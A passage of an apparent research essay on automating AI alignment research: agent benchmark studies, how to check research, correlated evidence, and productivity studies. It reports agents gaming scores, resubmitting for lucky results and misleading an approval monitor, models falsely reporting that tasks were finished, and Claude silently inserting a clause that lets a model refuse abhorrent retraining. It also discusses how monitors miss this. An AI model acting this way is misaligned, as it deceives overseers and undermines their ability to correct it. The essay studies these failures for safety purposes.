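Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help with jailbreaks either. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead. This seems to conflict with the April result, where different starting points helped a lot. One possible reason is that jailbreaks already had well-known remedies, which every team could find in its literature review and on the leaderboard. Even the agents that chose their own direction therefore depended on human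 ideas.

### Side effects

Chen and colleagues used three tests to check whether a method damaged a model's other abilities. They rejected a method for such damage only if, on one of the tests, the range of plausible scores after training fell entirely below the range before it. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a score could drop by about 11 points without the method being rejected.

The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures. For five of them, including deception and jailbreaks, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any single drop could be noise, but noise alone is unlikely to have lowered all ten scores. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the model's score on the mathematics test by 10 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later version of the study,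 claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

A developer might not accept a less sycophantic assistant that ignores more of its instructions. Testing with more questions would catch smaller drops in instruction following, but would also slow each attempt. Chen and colleagues kept the tests short because they repeated them for every method.

Side effects became a bigger obstacle when agents worked on all the problems at once. In two runs of a week each, twelve agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The overall score was again low unless most of the behaviours improved. On the smaller model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6, but another scored 48.0 by making the model refuse harmless requests more often. Chen and colleagues had expected this and rejected such methods automatically.

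Further attempts eventually stopped improving the results. On the larger model, the agents found their best acceptable method 80 hours before the run ended, and none of the 112 models they submitted afterwards beat it.

### Training a more capable model

Most plans for automated alignment research require AI systems to help align their successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a version in which each generation of agents works with people on alignment techniques for the next, and people delegate more of the work over time. The plan assumes that the first generation isn't secretly working against its developers. It also needs each generation to be only slightly more capable than the one before.

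Chen and colleagues tried a small version of one such step. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index. The early version had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early model and a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic says the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

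That figure overstates the result. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve ten behaviours in a Petri audit, and Chen and colleagues measured its success on the same behaviours with the same kind of audit. Anthropic's usual training has to cover many other behaviours. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, which developers use extensively to make models more capable. Still, a slightly weaker model got notably close on these ten behaviours with very little data.

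### Cheating

An agent that aims only for a high score will sometimes look for ways to raise it without doing the research. In April, the agents found several ways that no researcher had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and always chose that answer. Others trained many nearly identical models and kept the one that scored highest by luck, or recovered some of the hidden answers through the scoring system. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions reduced the cheating only when agents could submit about ten times in hundreds of hours.

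In August, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Some involved more than one kind:

| Kind of cheating | Cases |
|---|---|
| Submitting the same model again in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Making training data that imitated the benchmark | 10 |
| Misleading the monitor that approved methods | 8 |

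None of the 39 was a winning method in the study, and only one reached the top three for its failure, by getting a lucky score for a method that already worked.

The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, since plans to cheat still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

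*Aligning Autoresearch*, a later paper by researchers at Meta, suggests that monitors miss a lot. The researchers collected 169 records of AI research that contained cheating, most of which they had inserted. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms. However, picking out the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so this score doesn't show how many cases Anthropic missed.

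How much agents cheat also depends on how their work is scored. In another experiment, teams of Claude agents had to gather evidence for an essay, which an AI judge scored. After about 150 submissions, the essay had hardly changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, even after the researchers asked them to do better science.

The same researchers had much more success with a task whose score accidentally reached its maximum almost immediately. The agents couldn't raise it further, so they built their own harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They did the same when the researchers repeated the run. Two runs of one task are not much evidence, but they suggest that a target can distract agents from the work it is supposed to encourage.

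### Research without a ready-made score

Many research questions have no score for an agent to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, as in Anthropic's August study. They had six days, $3,000 for model fees and access to graphics processors, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

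The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and came up with ideas much like those of the original researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

The agents also made poor use of their chance to try many things. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model fees. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later noticed, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

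The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the contrast with Anthropic's results is large, especially since the agents used the same model as in August. An agent can learn from a critical review that something is wrong, but the review doesn't rank a hundred alternatives as a benchmark does.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Meta researchers asked an agent to create benchmarks of AI research ability that current models would find difficult. An agent can easily make a benchmark difficult by making it impossible, so an AI judge checked that each one was valid and that its tasks could be done.

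With no human direction, the agent chose its own subject and produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. For a test about whether scientists had properly answered their reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83% when a person had described the aim in one sentence, and 66% when the person had written detailed instructions and chosen the source material. Human advice also helped after another run stalled. A person told the agent to use longer tasks, complete source files and a better way of grading, and the agent's own model then scored 64%, compared with 88% without the advice.

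These comparisons mostly rest on single runs, and the detailed instructions came with better source material, so the instructions alone may not explain the improvement. They still suggest a reason human ideas added so little in Anthropic's August study. Before the agents started, people had already made most of the decisions that seem to need human judgement. They had chosen the failures, picked the benchmarks and checked examples from each one by hand.

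## Checking research that is produced faster than people can read it

In Anthropic's August study, agents wrote up 1,601 methods, each as a short paper, and a program scored them. Most alignment research has no such program, so somebody has to read the work and decide whether to believe it. Chen and colleagues say the success of alignment research is enormously hard to measure, and they had their agents work on benchmarks of particular failures instead.

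### When checking becomes the slow step

If good ideas are rare, even a strict test passes mostly bad ones. In the earlier example of an agent whose ideas work one time in a hundred, only about 17% of the ideas that passed were good. In general:

share of passing ideas that are good = *h* / (*h* + *f*(1 − *h*))

*h* is the share of ideas that are good, and *f* is the share of bad ideas that pass. The formula assumes that every good idea passes. With *h* at 1% and *f* at 5%, about 60 of 1,000 ideas pass, 10 of them good and 50 bad. An expert who spends eight hours on each of the 60 needs about 12 working weeks to find the 10 good ones.

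The time people spend checking results can cancel most of what agents save. Suppose an experiment takes people 30 hours to run and 2 hours to check, and half of the results are sound. Each sound result then takes 64 hours of people's time. If agents run the experiments but only one result in six is sound, people spend 12 hours checking for each sound result, a speed-up of about five times. But someone who didn't run the experiment may need longer to check it. At 10 hours per check, each sound result takes 60 hours, and the agents have saved almost no time.

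A second test helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also passes only 5% of bad ideas, two or three of the 50 bad ones remain, and 80% of the remaining ideas are good. If it makes similar mistakes and passes half of the 50, only 29% of the remaining ideas are good.

### How honest agents could produce a false verdict

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute describe how automating alignment research could end in disaster even if no agent intends harm. They worry about research that looks convincing but is wrong. They leave aside sabotage. They also leave aside research that simply fails, because people would then know they had no solution.

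Under one plan, AI agents and people produce an overall safety assessment of each new generation of AI, estimating the probability that the new system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If many assessments each put the risk of scheming at 1%, about one in a hundred of those systems should turn out to be scheming.

An assessment depends on many tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging how much an honesty test on a small model shows about a larger one, and whether the experiments cover enough situations. People make systematic errors in these judgements. An agent that learns from human approval will pick up those errors, and reviewers will tend to miss them because they make the same errors themselves.

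Human research contains errors of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find. One reason is that training on approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the rest. For example, reviewers might catch 80 out of 100 errors. If training removes 76 of those 80 and none of the others, 24 errors remain, and reviewers will miss 20 of them. Reviewers will also find only 4 errors instead of 80, which may make them trust the work more.

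Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which lets the model see that it is being tested for scheming. A reviewer might not think to look at the file names. Later, agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow at all, or invent measures on which other agents then try to improve their results. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that used it.

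Some of these problems have already appeared. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. The false reports are easy to catch because everyone knows the tasks are impossible. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a less obvious problem on very hard tasks, where an AI often gets something important wrong, seemingly because another AI's output misled it. This description is based mostly on one person's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer the newest models, but it is a reason to be cautious about having agents review each other.

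*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes a more recent case, an alignment experiment that used Claude Opus 5.5 to train a model on invented documents so that it would believe them. One of the beliefs was that it should accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause, without mentioning it, saying that a model may refuse to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. When tested, the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it had trained on, although the method worked for all the other unusual beliefs.

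Lundqvist suspects that Claude does worse work on tasks it dislikes. When pressed, Claude replied that it had added the clause itself, had recorded no reason in its notes, and had most likely copied a common idea. A single case can't show which explanation is right. For checking research, how the error was found matters more than what caused it. Consent stayed at exactly zero while everything else worked, which was odd enough to investigate. If the clause had only halved the rate of consent, the method would have seemed to work moderately well.

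### Why a hundred results can be worth three

A safety assessment could be badly wrong even if each result in it is sound on its own, because the results may share a weakness. Agents that run on the same model have the same training, human reviewers have biases in common, and groups of papers use the same methods and assumptions.

Suppose *n* results all estimate the same quantity with equal precision, and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*. One can think of each error as having a shared part, which makes up a fraction *r* of the variance, and a private part, which makes up the rest. Averaging makes the private parts cancel out but leaves the shared part untouched:

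variance of the average = (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) × variance of one result

With a hundred results and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance of their average is 0.307 times that of a single result. The average is therefore only about as precise as the average of three independent results (1/0.307 ≈ 3.3). Another 900 results would barely improve it. Someone who wrongly treated the hundred results as independent would report an error margin one tenth of a single result's, when the true margin is more than half.

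Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the probability of scheming is 50% before the papers are considered, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a one in five chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming agent would produce the same ten results as a harmless one. The probability of scheming is then about 17%.

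In practice nobody knows how correlated the papers' failures are. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but three results can depend on each other even when no two of them do, so comparing papers in pairs won't find every connection. The connections can also change. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

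Basing the assessment on a few decisive papers would leave people with less to read. But if an agent picks those papers out of thousands, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter, and choosing them is another task that is hard to supervise.

### Checking alignment work like ordinary science

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much empirical alignment work resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. Carlsmith calls research conceptual when thought is the only way to check it, regardless of how difficult the idea is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual in this sense because physicists could test it with mathematics and measurements.

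Empirical alignment research does well by this standard. Alignment researchers can look inside a model, change it and run it again within minutes, whereas neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain. Carlsmith therefore expects people to be able to check, and so automate, much of the empirical work. They could then use the automated work to find better ways of checking conceptual research.

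Experimenters could test a method for checking a model's answers by keeping recent results in string theory out of the model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then use the method while working with the model to try to arrive at those results. If they succeeded, the method would have let people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In philosophy, which has no answer key, experimenters could run a similar test by planting subtle mistakes in an argument, finding people who don't notice them, and seeing whether the method helps them find the mistakes.

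Planted mistakes can also give a rough idea of how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted mistakes along with 30 real ones, there are probably about 40 real ones in total, of which they missed about 10. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. If training has already removed the mistakes that people notice, the remaining ones will be harder to find, and the estimate will be too low.

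One objection to Carlsmith's plan is that ordinary science also rests on conceptual judgement. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, for which they had no good evidence. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this history to argue that science advances because later work exposes earlier mistakes, rather than because scientists judge well the first time. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

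Carlsmith accepts much of this. People still have to interpret experiments, and combining many kinds of evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual work. A company can repeat a training run after a mistake in ordinary AI development, but it might not be able to try again after a mistake in a safety assessment. Carlsmith replies that rival interpretations usually make different predictions, which researchers can test, and that building the first trustworthy automated researcher probably won't require major conceptual advances that can't be tested.

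That answer is convincing for something like sycophancy in today's models, where a wrong interpretation does little harm and a further experiment will probably expose it. It is much less convincing for the claim that a more capable system will behave well in situations too dangerous to try. Carlsmith suggests studying how models carry over what they learn from easy problems to slightly harder ones, and extrapolating, but someone would still have to judge whether the next step is like the previous ones.

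### Whether the client can recognise good work

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that the problem is the people giving the orders, because they don't know what they need or which requests make sense. The essay compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client still concludes that this is possible in principle after the expert explains that nobody can do it.

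A client who can't tell good work from bad will have trouble even choosing an expert. The essayist Paul Graham thought American cars were ugly because the people running the car companies had bad taste, and so couldn't tell which designers were good. Similarly, someone who can't tell good alignment research from bad can't train a model to produce the good kind. Worse, they won't notice the failure, so they can't correct it by trial and error.

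In Wentworth's main example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. The model only continues the text in a plausible way. A colleague looks inside it and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. The example dates from when many models only predicted text, and Wentworth thought at least 30% of the people hoping to outsource alignment would see the mistake. He expected real cases to be less obvious. The same kind of mistake is possible with any model, because an accurate measurement may not support the conclusion somebody draws from it.

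Better software could prevent some of these mistakes. Wentworth recalls an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until somebody put a little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. But as with other research tools, the software's designer would have to understand alignment. Wentworth's main advice to people who want to outsource the research is to learn more about the hard parts of alignment themselves. Even incomplete knowledge should make them somewhat more likely to notice a problem.

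A later reviewer on LessWrong replied, much as Leike had argued in 2022, that checking an idea is easier than having it. If that were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would be no more persuasive than someone with a wrong solution, which the reviewer doubts. An AI could also learn to explain its answers as clearly as possible. However, the reviewer noted that people who can't judge alignment research also can't tell whether good explanations in other fields carry over to it. A reckless company might also ask its AI for a plan, get a reckless one and follow it.

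How much easier research is to check than to produce depends on the claim. If an agent offers a counterexample to a definition of deception, a person can often confirm it in a minute. If the agent reports that the definition has no counterexamples, confirming that may take as much imagination as writing the definition did. Safety assessments mostly make this harder kind of claim, because they have to show that nothing important will go wrong. Experts can also disagree about which research is good. In TASTE, experienced researchers agreed on which proposals were better barely more often than chance until they discussed them.

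### Leike's workarounds and Pfau's reply

Leike, who proposed the automated research helper in 2022, now works at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January, Leike (2026) reports that Anthropic devoted much of its 2025 research on supervision to hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, but made little progress. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable answers didn't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve.

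Automated alignment research is a hard, fuzzy task, but Leike thinks developers can get around much of the difficulty. Agents can work on problems where progress can already be measured, for example by the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong supervision. For other problems, people can write a grading rubric, see how agents exploit it, and revise it until cheating is harder than doing interesting work. Agents without much research taste can also try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results many times. As long as automated researchers are only about as good as human ones, people can read and understand their work.

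Repeating an experiment helps rule out luck, but not a mistake that every repetition shares. If Lundqvist had run the experiment ten times with the same documents, the clause would have spoiled every run. One reader of Leike's post also doubted that the metric "performance gap recovered" reflects the hard part of the problem it is supposed to measure.

Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the AI Security Institute's paper, responded to Leike's post with three objections, and Leike answered each of them:

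| Pfau's objection | Leike's answer |
|---|---|
| Science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Research by one model, or a few similar ones, loses this protection. | This is a real worry, but people will still evaluate the important results for some time, and can change the agents' instructions when they find a shared error. |
| Fuzzy judgements occur throughout the work, for example in deciding what to plot or which pattern to mention, so nobody can check them all. | Most of these judgements don't matter much. |
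| As models go beyond human ability, there are fewer human examples to learn from, and training relies more on people's unreliable preferences. | An automated researcher at human level doesn't have to go far beyond human ability, and developers can collect examples from alignment researchers. |

Leike also conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points of the plan. His answer to the second objection is probably true of most small choices, but nobody knows beforehand which choices matter. The one-sentence clause in Lundqvist's documents determined the result.

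Pfau also warned that an agent reading many papers' worth of its own results in a week may, like an experienced scientist, develop good research taste that it can't explain. People would then have to either let it choose the direction of research without understanding its choices, or slow it down.

### Held-out tests and methods written up in advance

Held-out tests are the most established protection against research that only looks successful. In the August study, they gave good reason to think that the agents' methods did more than exploit the benchmarks. But a held-out test can only reveal failures it covers, and a new set of sycophancy questions may miss the same failures as the old set.

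Getting trained behaviour to carry over to new situations is a serious problem for alignment in particular. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A useful held-out test therefore has to differ from the training in the ways that real use will. For example, a method that stops a model from giving in to mistaken beliefs in short conversations should also be tested on long ones, and on tasks where the mistaken belief is buried in a document. Testers can include only the differences they think of, and they can't yet include situations that arise only with more capable models.

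A held-out test also becomes less reliable once agents have seen their scores on it many times. Someone then has to design and check a new one.

Writing up a method before seeing the results prevents an agent from analysing the same data in many ways and reporting whichever analysis looks best. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to show one. This is a bigger danger than it was with human researchers, because agents can run 20 analyses in minutes. Committing to one analysis in advance removes the danger, provided that agents can't write up a thousand methods and hide the 950 that failed. An automatic public record of every attempt would prevent them from hiding failures.

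Making the plan public from the start and keeping the test questions secret would not have saved Lundqvist's experiment, because the extra clause would still have been in the training documents. To find it, somebody had to read the documents or wonder about the strange result.

### Checking how the work was done

People seldom judge research only by reading it. Carlsmith compares this with a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because most people couldn't invent one. The same alibi would prove little if it came from someone who could easily invent it. Similarly, a carefully written paper used to be modest evidence of careful work because careful writing takes effort, but a language model can write a careful-looking paper about a careless experiment.

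Reviewers therefore need other evidence of how AI research was produced. The most convenient is the agent's written reasoning, which Anthropic's monitors relied on to catch cheating, but it may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team now prioritises methods that inspect a model's internal activity. These methods might show that an agent doubted a result it presented as certain, but they can't reveal errors the agent doesn't recognise, which are the kind Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

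### Splitting a judgement into parts

Reviewers can break the task of judging a paper into smaller questions. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about whether a result is sound, narrowing their disagreement until a person has to decide only one point. The hope is that the person can settle this point even if they can't judge the whole paper.

The claim that a lie detector will work on a new model can be split into parts. One is whether the code used the right data, which a programmer can check. Another is whether the tests included statements that are true but misleading, which anyone can check by reading them. But somebody must also judge how much a test on a model trained to lie shows about a model that learned to lie by itself. Experts may disagree about that, and splitting it further will not turn it into a question of fact. Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting claims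 this way worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole. It is an open question whether that is true of the judgements that matter most in alignment.

Combining reviewers' answers into an overall judgment is also hard. Debate and similar methods mostly treat a claim as a chain of logical steps, so that the conclusion holds if every step does, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. Suppose four lines of evidence each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and a system is dangerous only if all four are wrong. The chance of this is about 1 in 160,000 if they fail independently, but 1 in 20 if they all fail together. The reviewers' answers on the four lines of evidence don't show which figure is correct.

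Bowkis and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers draw diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, as engineers who assess the safety of other systems already do. They also suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that contain most of the findings. A separate agent would test the condensed version by using it to predict the original papers' conclusions. People would have much less to read, but the condensed version would repeat any mistake the original papers shared.

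They also propose an exercise to measure how well checking works. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would look for them with the help of its own agents. Repeating this with different review procedures would show which kinds of error get through. Because the first team would know where the errors are, the teams could score the results without waiting years to learn the answer to a real alignment question.

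### Theory as a filter

Theory can rule out some bad ideas before anybody runs an experiment, because a proof that no method of a certain type can work saves people from checking each attempt. Software can check formal proofs of any length, so agents can produce them quickly without overloading human readers. People still have to check that the definitions in the proof describe what they care about. A valid proof that a system never "deceives" is of little use if its definition of deception leaves out misleading people with true statements.

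Theory might also help with failures too rare to show up in tests. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 tests will reveal no failures. If people used the same model ten million times a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, hopes to estimate such probabilities without having to observe a failure. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the intended process:

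1. Researchers monitor a model's training and detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. They use this structure to improve an estimator, which works out how the model will behave from the algorithm it has learned instead of from samples of its behaviour.
3. They give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will meet, and it estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. They train the model to make that probability smaller.

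This is still a hope. Winer, speaking only for himself, says ARC needs, among other things, estimators that work for a wide range of computations before the process is possible. Somebody would also have to define catastrophic failure precisely and describe the inputs realistically, and both tasks require the kind of judgement that agents and reviewers get wrong.

Even an imprecise estimate of this kind could be useful, because its errors would probably be mostly independent of those in behavioural tests. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experiments gave as much information as about 3.3 independent ones. Adding a theoretical estimate as precise as one experiment and independent of the rest would raise that figure by 1, while another hundred experiments would raise it by only about 0.04.

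## How far tools can replace scarce top researchers

Every way of checking alignment research eventually depends on someone who can tell good work from bad, and few people have much practice at this. Tools could ease the shortage by letting less experienced people do what the best researchers do. They could also help the best researchers get more done, which is useful but leaves the field just as dependent on them.

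Economists call a tool a substitute for an expert if it can take the expert's place, and a complement if it makes the expert more valuable. One test is to give the tool to a novice and an expert. The tool is a substitute if the novice then does as well as the expert, and a complement if the gap between them grows.

Suppose a novice produces one useful result a year and a top researcher produces five. A program that finds every flaw in a definition of deception might raise the novice's output to five without changing the expert's, because the expert would have found the flaws anyway. An agent that runs any experiment overnight might let both run four times as many experiments. The novice would then produce four results and the expert 20. The gap would grow from four results to 16, although the expert would still be five times as productive.

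### How much science depends on a few people

A small share of scientists write a large share of the papers. In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this rule implies that 61% of authors write only one, and that the 6% who write at least ten produce about 45% of all papers.

One way to test how much science needs its top researchers is to see what happens when one is suddenly gone. This is a better test than counting their papers, because well-known scientists get more funding and more offers to collaborate, and somebody else might have made the same discoveries a year later.

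In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active in research. They compared the scientists' coauthors at medical schools, 47 per scientist on average, with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who hadn't died. After a death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed lower. If all 47 coauthors were equally productive, the loss would equal the work of about 2.4 to 3.8 of them, in addition to the dead scientist's own work.

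The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas. The drop was larger for those who worked on topics closely related to their dead colleague's, and for those whose colleague had been especially widely cited. It was no larger when the colleague had good connections to the main funding agency, which makes it less likely that losing the colleague's influence was the main cause.

So nobody fully replaced the scientists who died, but each coauthor lost less than a tenth of their own output. The study covers only established faculty, not students, and doesn't measure the value of the dead scientists' own discoveries, so it can't show how many times better the best scientists are than their colleagues.

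Leading scientists can also hold a field back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the subfields of 452 life scientists who died early in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published far fewer papers in those subfields, but everyone else published 8.6% more on average, and the additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. A tool that gave every alignment researcher the taste of today's leading figures might raise the average quality of projects but still keep out some of the best new ideas.

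### Who gains more from AI

Studies of other kinds of work disagree about whether AI helps novices or experts more. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies for workers to send to customers, and workers with access to it resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less skilled workers became faster and did better work, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it.

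The assistant was trained on records of conversations, including those of the best workers, and seems to have passed on some of their habits. This is close to what Wentworth hoped a research tool might do. But a support worker handles many conversations a day and soon learns whether each customer is satisfied, so good habits are easy to identify.

Writing shows a similar pattern. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave a random subset of 453 professionals access to ChatGPT for short writing tasks. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The gap between weaker and stronger writers also narrowed.

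*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern among 758 management consultants, but only on tasks that suited the AI. Consultants who had started below average improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%. On a task the researchers designed so that the AI tended to give a convincing wrong answer, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those who worked without it.

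Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor. It made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well gained 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, and the others did 8 to 10% worse. An early draft suggested that the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. Later analysis suggested that the difference came from which advice the owners chose to follow and how they acted on it.

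All these studies used much weaker models than today's, so the sizes of the gains are out of date. Their results probably differ depending on whether users had to judge the advice, and that distinction remains relevant. Novices gain most from advice that is usually right or whose mistakes are obvious, while experts have the advantage when users must decide which advice to ignore.

In an invented example, a novice working alone makes the right decision 40% of the time and an expert 80%. The novice follows all of a tool's advice. The expert accepts the good advice but spots nine out of ten bad suggestions and relies on their own judgement in those cases.

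| Tool's advice | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Right 70% of the time | 70% | 92% | 22 points |
| Right 30% of the time | 30% | 80% | 50 points |

The same tool could therefore narrow the gap between novices and top researchers in one part of alignment research and widen it in another. A novice can usually tell whether an agent's fix for a coding error works. But a novice who asks whether a definition of deception is good enough may get a fluent, mistaken answer and have no way to tell that it's wrong.

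### Evidence for replacement on measurable failures

The best evidence that AI can replace alignment researchers comes from the August study of ten measurable failures. Agents that chose their own direction did about as well as agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may therefore not need experienced researchers to guide them on this kind of problem.

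They also warn that the experiment tests only whether a person needs to choose the starting point, not whether human ideas help, because all the agents had read the same published methods before they began. In a smaller experiment on sycophancy, agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with the literature review and 20.7% without it. When agents couldn't read each other's results, their score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from one run, and the complete system's score differed by six points between the two comparisons, so this is weak evidence that either feature helped. But a benefit from the literature review would fit the agents' choice of methods. Nearly all their sycophancy methods were versions of a published technique, which means they took over the work of choosing and improving remedies that people had invented.

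The 28 researchers may also not be the strongest in the field. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at leading AI companies might produce better ideas because they have stronger incentives, more resources and more time. The study is good evidence that agents can match fairly experienced researchers on failures that can be scored, but it didn't compare agents with the few alignment researchers who are hardest to replace.

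In general AI research, agents have done much worse against a stronger human result. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

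Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous assessment, but 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much its method slowed training. Sol also seems to have relied on earlier methods. Both models repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing, and Sol didn't mention it at all.

Newer models had probably seen the paper during training, but they still didn't match its result. So they had trouble implementing the right idea as well as finding it.

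The paper was a demanding standard because its method had already succeeded, and most human researchers given the same assignment would probably fail to match it too. In August, by contrast, agents beat ideas that were unrefined first attempts, and the agents could look up published methods. Both results make sense if agents are good at searching known methods for a small improvement but still poor at inventing a method as good as a successful paper's.

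### When experiments become cheap

David Africa's March forecast argues that cheap execution makes the best researchers more valuable. Africa expects AI to automate a task sooner if people can check the output cheaply, the task is well specified, feedback is fast, there is plenty of training data, and the task draws on few fields. By these criteria, research work falls into four categories, listed here from the soonest to the last that Africa expects AI to automate:

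- **Specified execution**, such as running a known benchmark on a new model.
- **Open-ended technical work**, such as designing a new test for sycophancy.
- **Formalisation**, such as defining deception precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing.
- **Strategic judgement**, such as deciding which dangers the field should study.

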